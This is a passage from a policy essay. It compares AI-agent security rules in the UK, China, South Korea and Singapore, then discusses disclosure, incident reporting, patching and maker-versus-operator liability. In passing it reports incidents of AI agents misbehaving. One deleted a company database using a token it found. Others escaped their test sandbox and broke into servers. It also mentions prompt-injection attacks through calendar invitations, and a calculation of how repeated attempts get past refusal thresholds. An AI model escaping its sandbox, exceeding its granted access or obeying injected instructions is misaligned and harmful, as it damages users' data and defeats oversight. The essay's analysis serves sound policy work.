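On the security side, the UK government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Developers give it access by agreement, often before release. The institute is not a regulator, so it cannot demand access to a model or delay its launch. If its testers find that a stranger's email can hijack an agent, they can tell the developer, who decides what to do. The government gains expert knowledge of the newest models with little burden on developers, but only if they are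 willing to cooperate.

Britain's binding security duties apply to hardware. Since April 2024, makers of phones, cameras and other connected consumer devices have had to avoid universal default passwords, provide a contact for reporting flaws and state how long they will supply security updates. The developer of a coding agent that someone downloads to a laptop has no equivalent duty. That could change, because the government promised in its October budget to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches. It has not said whether it wants civil liability, statutory duties for vendors, or both (Martin, 2026, *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*).

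Neither the Law Commission's proposals nor the device rules treat agents separately from other software. The Joint Committee found that large AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability through contracts to deployers, who are often less able to spot a risk or prevent the harm. This concern also applies to agents.

### China

China's interim measures, binding since August 2023, require companies to complete a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, a consumer chatbot cannot launch until officials accept its filing. The measures exempt developers that do not serve the public, so they would not cover tests like those that led to the 2026 break-ins.

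Despite its name, the security assessment resembles quality control. A national standards committee issued the testing standard in February 2024, and it became a national standard in 2025. It lists 31 risks, most of them about content, such as political material and discrimination. Testers ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of at least 300 questions that it should not answer. It may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of harmless questions, so a provider can't pass with a model that refuses everything.

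These are maximum failure rates, so a determined user can get around them by trying repeatedly. A model can pass while answering 5% of forbidden questions. If attempts were independent, a user of such a model would have a 51% chance of getting at least one answer after 14 attempts and a 95% chance after 60. The standard also gives providers some security duties, such as monitoring user input for injection attacks and reassessing the model after important updates. But a question-and-answer test would not reveal that an agent will delete a database using a token it finds in an unrelated file.

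China's policy on agents deals with actions more directly. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that the CAC and two economic ministries issued "implementation opinions" on 8 May 2026. A CAC official named privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control as the main security risks, according to Sinocism's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026). Such opinions set priorities for officials and expectations for companies, but don't themselves create penalties.

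Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes a full translation of the Chinese opinions, which call for clear boundaries between decisions that only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions that an agent may make alone. The user keeps the final say over all of them, and the agent must not exceed what the user has authorised, a rule the PocketOS agent would have broken. But the opinions don't specify which actions fall into each category, so someone still has to decide whether each deletion needs approval. A user who finds approval requests tedious may just approve everything in advance.

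Under the opinions, regulators are to decide which uses to permit in sensitive sectors and to apply filing, testing and product recalls there. Agents for entertainment and office work get lighter treatment, mostly self-assessment, reporting and platforms' own rules. A coding agent would probably fall into the lighter group even though it can destroy a company's data, so China may end up with the same gap as the European Union.

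The security measures include research into testing agents, defences against data poisoning and tampering, and early warnings about flaws in the tools agents use. Officials are also to explore a registration platform that would give agents digital identities. The platform could help investigators find whoever is responsible for an agent that has entered someone else's server, if the agent is registered and uses its own identity.

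Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts think fears of runaway agents are overstated, because people can set hard limits through computing quotas, credit ceilings, permissions and shutdowns. Two months after the opinions appeared, OpenAI's agents got around the isolation of their test environment. Hard limits are still the best protection available, but someone has to test whether the agent itself can get around them.

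Later Chinese measures on agents are mostly voluntary or at an early stage. In September, the government issued a new AI safety framework that covers agents, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). In November, 20 organisations including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent signed a convention with eight commitments, among them better security defences and ways to verify agents (ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026)). The industry ministry is tightening the network-access rules for devices with built-in agents, according to the headline of China News Service's *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026). This last step could have more force, because phones in China already need a licence before they can connect to public networks.

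Binding rules have had a quicker effect on companion chatbots. China's measures on humanlike AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, and ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen switched off their customised agents around that date, according to China Money Network's *China’s New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026). The measures concern emotional dependence and exclude workplace assistants, so they do little about an agent that misuses a password.

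### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The Act is binding and covers "high-impact" systems, very large models and transparency.

High-impact systems are those used in listed areas such as healthcare, hiring and lending. CSET's English translation of the *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* also lists student assessment and decisions about eligibility for public services. Operators must manage risks, have a plan to protect users, let a person supervise and intervene, and document these measures. The law firm Cooley (2026) adds that they must "make efforts" to assess the effects on fundamental rights, which is a weaker duty. The operator of an agent that ranks job applicants would therefore already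 have duties in South Korea, whereas the EU has postponed most of its equivalent duties until December 2027.

The rules for large models apply to those trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as California's and ten times the EU's. Operators must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. They must also submit the results to the science ministry. A large model used in a listed area must meet both sets of duties, as the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* points out.

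Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, reports that South Korea was the first country to set safety requirements for such models. The EU's duties had applied since August 2025 and California's since 1 January, so the claim is true only of countries.

These duties are closer to product regulation than to security regulation. The Act does not tell operators to describe an attacker or stage attacks, although someone managing the risks of a powerful model should do both. Much of the practical detail is in lower-ranking documents. According to the law firm Baker Botts, ministerial notices specify what to document and when to file, while guidelines supply non-binding checklists. An older network law covers hacking and requires online service providers to report intrusions within 24 hours.

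A 2025 assessment of the draft decree, published by the privacy association IAPP, argued that the law's regulatory functions were largely symbolic because the government had put industrial promotion so far ahead of oversight. The penalties support this view. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. But the ministry can investigate violations and order companies to stop or correct them. It also has a legal right to safety results that Britain's AI Security Institute can only request.

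The Act has no separate rules for agents, but its definition of an AI system allows for varying degrees of autonomy and is broad enough to include them. Few safety duties would apply to a coding agent built on a smaller model, even if it had administrator access to a bank's servers, because the threshold is based on the computing used in training rather than on what the agent can access.

### Singapore

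Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI deals with that access directly. The government launched it on 22 January 2026 as guidance for organisations that deploy agents (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). Baker McKenzie (2026) lists the framework's four parts as assessing and bounding risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, using technical controls, and enabling users to act responsibly.

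Limiting the risks mostly means choosing tasks where a mistake would be tolerable, then giving the agent only the access it needs for them (least privilege). Each agent should also have its own identity, and the organisation should be able to take it offline. If this advice had been followed, the PocketOS agent would not have had access to the all-purpose token.

Under the framework, organisations should make people accountable by dividing responsibilities in advance among managers, developers, security staff and users, and by agreeing with outside suppliers who handles what. A person should approve actions that are high-stakes or hard to reverse, such as deleting data or making a payment. Because people may come to trust an agent too much and approve requests without reading them, the framework recommends training them and checking whether their oversight still works. This advice is sensible,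 since many experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent switch to automatic approval.

The product-type measures are testing whole tasks before deployment, releasing the agent gradually and monitoring it continuously afterwards. They would suit a customer-service agent that issues wrong refunds. Access limits would help less there, because the agent must be allowed to issue refunds.

Compliance with Singapore's framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, whether they built or bought them, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. Singapore has no general statute on strict product liability, so an injured person would usually have to rely on a contract or prove negligence. As with the American guidance, a court could treat the framework as evidence of reasonable care.

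### The four compared

Incident reporting depends mostly on older data and cybersecurity laws. In Britain, an organisation that loses personal data, even by accidentally destroying it, must normally tell the data protection regulator within 72 hours if people are at risk. Had PocketOS been British, it might have had to report its deleted customer records, even though no attacker was involved. In Singapore, an organisation must report a serious personal data breach within three days of concluding that the breach is notifiable. China gives most network operators four hours to report major cybersecurity incidents.

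As in the United States, these duties generally fall on the organisation whose data or network was affected, even if a developer's agent caused the breach. South Korea's monitoring duty for large models comes closest to putting a similar duty on developers.

| | United Kingdom | China | South Korea | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks before release | Government testing, by agreement | Mandatory assessment and filing for many public generative AI services; planned for agents in sensitive sectors | Operators assess their own high-impact systems and large models | Testing recommended |
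| Incident reporting | Personal data breaches, within 72 hours | Major cybersecurity incidents, usually within four hours | Intrusions, within 24 hours; large-model operators must also monitor safety incidents | Serious personal data breaches, within three days |
| Recall power | Covers unsafe consumer goods; doubtful for standalone software | Planned for agents in sensitive sectors | No specific recall power, but the ministry can order violations to stop | None specific to agents |
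| Adversarial testing | By the AI Security Institute, without power to block release | Agent security tests under study; filing tests use prepared questions | Not expressly required by the Act | No binding duty |
| Access control | Password rules for connected devices; none for agents | Policy that agents stay within the user's authorisation | Human supervision of high-impact systems; no specific limits on agents' access | Least privilege and separate identities, both voluntary |

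## Where do the two kinds of regulation get in each other's way?

A company subject to both kinds of regulation can face contradictory duties. If an agent has a dangerous flaw, product-defect rules favour telling every customer about it, while security rules favour hiding it from attackers. The two kinds of regulation also conflict over whether regulators may punish companies for what they report, how quickly a company may change a certified product, and whether the maker or the operator is responsible for unsafe settings.

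### Publicity and secrecy

A recall depends on owners hearing about the fault, and NHTSA publishes crash-test results so buyers can compare cars. The NRC, by contrast, keeps details of weaknesses at nuclear plants secret. With AI agents, publishing a test result can help both customers and attackers. For example, a report that an agent obeys instructions hidden in calendar invitations gives a company a reason to disconnect its calendar, but it also shows a thief where to hide the instructions.

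On 8 November 2026 the Associated Press reported that CAISSI, the Commerce Department's small AI testing centre, had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said anonymously that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring more attention and money to the centre, whose budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

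The White House did not answer the agency's specific questions about the centre, but sent a statement that mentioned its new task force and a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers. There may be a good security reason for the secrecy, but the government has not given one, even though members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. Britain's AI Security Institute still publishes research on dangerous abilities, so a government can do this kind of testing and still publish.

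Publicity can help attackers even when it reveals no technical details. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, told listed companies to announce a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it mattered to investors. One of its commissioners, Peirce (2023), objected that the required descriptions of companies' defences could give criminals "a roadmap on which companies to target and how to attack them". That November, before the rule took effect, the ransomware gang AlphV complained to the SEC that one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, had not disclosed the gang's attack. Banking groups later told the SEC that hackers had weaponised the rule, according to GARP (2025), an association of risk managers. AlphV was using the threat of publicity to extract a ransom, which doesn't require technical details. The rule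 already let companies omit details if disclosing them would hinder repairs.

The best compromise is to publish in stages. In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek showed that they could take over a Jeep Cherokee through its internet connection. They had shared their work with the manufacturer for about nine months, and it released a patch days before they went public and recalled 1.4 million vehicles afterward. The researchers described the attack but held back part of the code needed to repeat it, so owners learned what could happen and what to do, while criminals got less help.

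An agent's provider could similarly announce the danger and a precaution immediately and release the exact attack later. Attacks that work on one model often work on others, so competing providers would need the details before the public gets them. Nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection, so if the provider waited for one, the details might stay secret forever. A deadline would prevent this, like the 90 days that security researchers commonly give software makers.

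### Reporting and liability

Companies have less reason to report a failure if a regulator or a court can use the report against them. Danish air traffic controllers faced this problem until 2001, when a new law made reporting compulsory but kept the reports confidential and protected controllers who reported their own mistakes promptly. They filed 980 reports in the year after the law, up from 15 in the year before it. The added reports gave investigators far more to learn from, though they don't prove that flying became safer.

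The United States had acted earlier, after a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington in December 1974, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction about their approach. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake, and United had warned its own pilots but not other airlines' pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting scheme, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports.

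Pilots can report their mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes names from the reports and publishes the lessons. A pilot who reports an inadvertent violation within ten days normally avoids a penalty, but the protection excludes crimes, accidents and deliberate violations. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes using the scheme after missing part of a radio instruction, which another transmission had drowned out, and flying into restricted airspace. Accascina thinks AI companies need a similar system, with confidential reports and public lessons.

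In November 2026 the White House task force urged federal agencies to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report cybersecurity vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith. It also asked for fewer duplicate reporting rules and more protection from punitive action for critical infrastructure operators, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a newsletter from the think tank CSIS.

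The proposal mainly concerns companies that suffer AI-driven attacks, whereas a pilot who reports to NASA is usually admitting a mistake. A closer equivalent to the pilot would be a developer reporting that its own agent had broken into somebody's server. In October the task force warned developers that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as Stan reported, and said disclosure was not optional. If agencies treat those disclosures as compulsory, they may not count as voluntary, and the developers could miss out on the leniency.

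Companies could also lose their existing protection for sharing warnings about threats, because the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is due to expire in December, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026).

Leniency is harder to justify for developers than for pilots, because a careless pilot risks their own life, while a careless developer mostly risks other people's property. Regulators would also depend heavily on developers to report intrusions, since many victims don't notice them. Air traffic controllers, by contrast, can see a plane stray without a report, as Justin Flores points out in a reader comment on Accascina's article. Flores also says the public knew nothing of the summer's AI break-ins until the providers chose to disclose them, which is an overstatement because Hugging Face disclosed its break-in before OpenAI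 did.

The best available solution is to protect the report without excusing the conduct it describes. After a plane crash, the NTSB's conclusions about the cause are inadmissible in a lawsuit for damages, but families can still sue using other evidence. A developer that reports promptly could likewise avoid a fine but still owe compensation to the company whose systems its agent broke into. The victim would need evidence that only the developer holds, so the developer should be protected only if it preserves that evidence.

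GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends trying out legal protection for candid early reports, specifying which data developers must keep, and requiring independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses. It also recommends that compulsory reports cover near misses and failures during training, testing and internal use. California officials said that the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's reporting threshold, so legal protection for reports would have achieved little in that case without a wider duty to report.

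Who receives the reports matters too. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, examines reporting in nine safety-critical industries and compares schemes run by regulators with those run by agencies without regulatory powers. CSET proposes running compulsory and voluntary channels together, with a third for the public. A public channel would be especially useful for open models, which people can run without the developer's knowledge. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) calls for independent reporting on these models. It cites University of Toronto researchers who demonstrated that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads.

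### Fast patches and stable certificates

Conformity assessment works best when a product stays the same afterwards, but security often requires changing it quickly. American medical-device law normally doesn't require a new review for a change that only strengthens cybersecurity and has no other effect on the device, as the FDA has explained in guidance since at least 2016. Since 2023, makers of new connected devices have also had to give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing flaws, including urgent patches outside the regular schedule.

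Even a necessary patch can be dangerous. In 2017 the medical company Abbott released new software for about 465,000 American pacemakers, because an attacker near a patient could have drained the battery or changed the heart's pacing. The FDA reviewed this update before its release. In earlier updates, about 0.003% of devices had stopped working completely, so updating all the pacemakers could be expected to disable about

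465,000 × 0.00003 ≈ 14

The FDA knew of no patient whom an attacker had harmed this way. It advised patients to discuss the update with their doctors at the next regular visit. This was a reasonable compromise between the patch's small, measured risk and the risk of an attack, which nobody could quantify.

Even when a patch is allowed, hospitals might not install it. In 2022 the FBI cited research that found known critical vulnerabilities in 53% of the connected medical and other smart devices in hospitals.

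Under United Nations vehicle rules, authorities certify the maker's procedures as well as the car. Regulation R155 requires the maker to have a system for managing cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life, and R156 requires one for managing software updates. Authorities check both systems at least every three years. Before each update, the maker works out whether the change affects anything the authorities approved, such as the brakes. If it does, the maker needs their approval again. Otherwise, the maker records its reasoning and sends the update. If an installation fails, the vehicle must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

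The European Union has applied these rules to all new cars since July 2024. Porsche stopped selling its petrol-powered Macan and 718 models there that year because their older electronics did not comply, but kept selling them elsewhere. Little public evidence exists on how many attacks the rules have prevented, but they do let makers fix most security flaws without waiting for official approval.

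Releasing security updates quickly can also cause harm. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to all its customers at once, crashing about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. The company now releases such updates in stages, which limits the damage from a faulty update but leaves the last customers exposed to attackers for longer.

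Regulators could apply the FDA's distinction to agents. A patch that only removes an agent's permission to send email should need no new approval, but a provider that retrains the model should have to rerun the original tests. During an attack, the provider could restrict permissions immediately and release the retrained model later. The FDA also lets makers of AI devices get advance approval for a described set of changes, which could save time on routine retraining.

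### Makers and operators

Product law mostly makes manufacturers responsible, while security law also imposes duties on operators, such as the company that runs a nuclear plant. An AI agent's provider chooses its default settings, but the deployer often decides which files and accounts it can access.

When a supplier and its customer could both have prevented a loss, each can blame the other. In 2024 criminals used stolen passwords to take data from customers of Snowflake, a cloud database company. The victims included AT&T and Ticketmaster, and investigators warned roughly 165 organisations that they might be affected. The accounts lacked a second login step, and investigators found no break-in at Snowflake itself. Snowflake blamed its customers' settings, but it did not let administrators make the second step compulsory until July, after the thefts, and did not make it the default for new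 accounts until October.

In its first explanation of the deleted home directories, OpenAI similarly pointed out that users had given the agent full access. An operator should be responsible for granting unnecessary permissions, but a maker should not escape liability by offering a safe setting that few people use. Under the reasoning in the General Motors wheel case, widespread use of full access would be foreseeable. The provider should therefore ship an agent with narrow permissions, make it easy to add only the ones a task needs, and keep a record of who changed them. If a deployer then lets a scheduling agent delete databases, the deployer should bear most of the responsibility.

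This division would leave smaller deployers with duties they can meet, since they can choose permissions but can't inspect a model's training. The division would have been simpler to apply to the 2026 break-ins, because OpenAI and Anthropic had built the models and also ran the tests. In *Out of Bounds*, Mehta (2026) sees flaws in both the developers' cybersecurity and the structures that regulate AI.

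### Designing for both

Some of these conflicts arise because one group of people analyses accidents and another analyses attacks. Qi and colleagues cite a US government research programme on safe machine learning that expressly excluded work on protecting systems against adversaries. In 2013 and 2014, William Young and Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) proposed a method for analysing both together, often called STPA-Sec, which starts from the losses an organisation must prevent, whatever their cause.

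1. List the losses that the organisation cannot accept.
2. Identify the states of the system that could lead to them.
3. Map who or what gives each command, and what information they receive in return.
4. Work out when a command would be dangerous, for instance because it comes too late, in the wrong order or when it shouldn't come at all.
5. Find possible causes, both accidental and deliberate, and add limits that prevent the loss.

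For PocketOS, the loss would be its customers' data, and the dangerous state would be one in which a single command can delete the database and its backups. The analysts might require a separate backup as well as the delay Railway added. Both limits work whatever the reason for the command, provided the agent cannot change them.

STPA-Sec extends a method that Leveson developed for accidents. Leveson reports a test in which the Electric Power Research Institute, an American research body, had experts try several methods on a nuclear plant design. Only those using Leveson's method found the sequence of events that had led to a real plant incident, which none of the experts knew about. The result is encouraging, but the test concerned accidents, not attacks.

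Christoph Schmittner, Zhendong Ma and Peter Puschner tried the security version on a hybrid car's battery system in 2016. They found several limitations in how it handled security and proposed changes to better identify attack scenarios. A year later, Ivo Friedberg and colleagues applied a modified version to part of a power grid. These trials show that engineers can use the approach on real designs, but not that it prevents more losses than separate safety and security reviews do.

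The method also doesn't produce a failure rate, so a regulator still has to decide how much protection is enough. It covers only the losses that analysts think of. For a general-purpose agent, that list could be very long, and few analysts would have included an illegal contract for onions. Regulators could reasonably require this analysis for agents with access to important systems, while still counting ordinary failures and running simulated attacks. Engineers can use the method to settle conflicts between technical requirements, but governments still have to decide who should be told about a failure and who should pay for it.

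### Who should take the lead

Treasury Secretary Bessent and the sponsors of the liability bills want the threat of lawsuits to make developers careful. This requires few officials and gives developers a reason to use precautions that no regulator has thought of. But it leaves open who is liable, and Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects the administration's approach to cause disputes over who pays. Lawsuits also usually come after the harm, too late to warn the next target of an attack.

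Supporters of a security-led approach would give more of the work to agencies that already handle cyberattacks. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report that recommends adding AI to the government's list of critical infrastructure and putting the cybersecurity agency CISA in charge. Companies would gain access to more federal services and tools. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, argues in CFR's *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that industry self-regulation can work if the government and others take part. CISA could spread a warning much faster than a court could decide a case, but it has less reason to count wrong refunds or lost job applications.

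More than a dozen advocacy groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, want the government to write binding safety standards. Their September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), also calls for mandatory independent audits and for states to keep the right to go further. The groups complain that the public and lawmakers lack meaningful insight into what unreleased models can do.

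Secrecy is the main objection to letting security agencies lead. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that the administration's framework for advanced AI had no process for companies to report publicly on incidents that models cause before release. The White House planned to keep the framework itself secret, and the few industry representatives who had seen it were largely relying on memory. Companies will find it hard to follow rules they can't read, and outsiders can't check whether officials enforce them.

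Lawsuits can make internal documents public, but many end in private settlements. Security agencies could meet much of the objection to secrecy by publishing how many incident reports they receive, what kinds of harm occurred and whether companies fixed the causes, while withholding instructions for repeating an attack. California plans something like this. Its incident reports are exempt from public records requests, but from 2027 the state must publish an anonymised summary every year.
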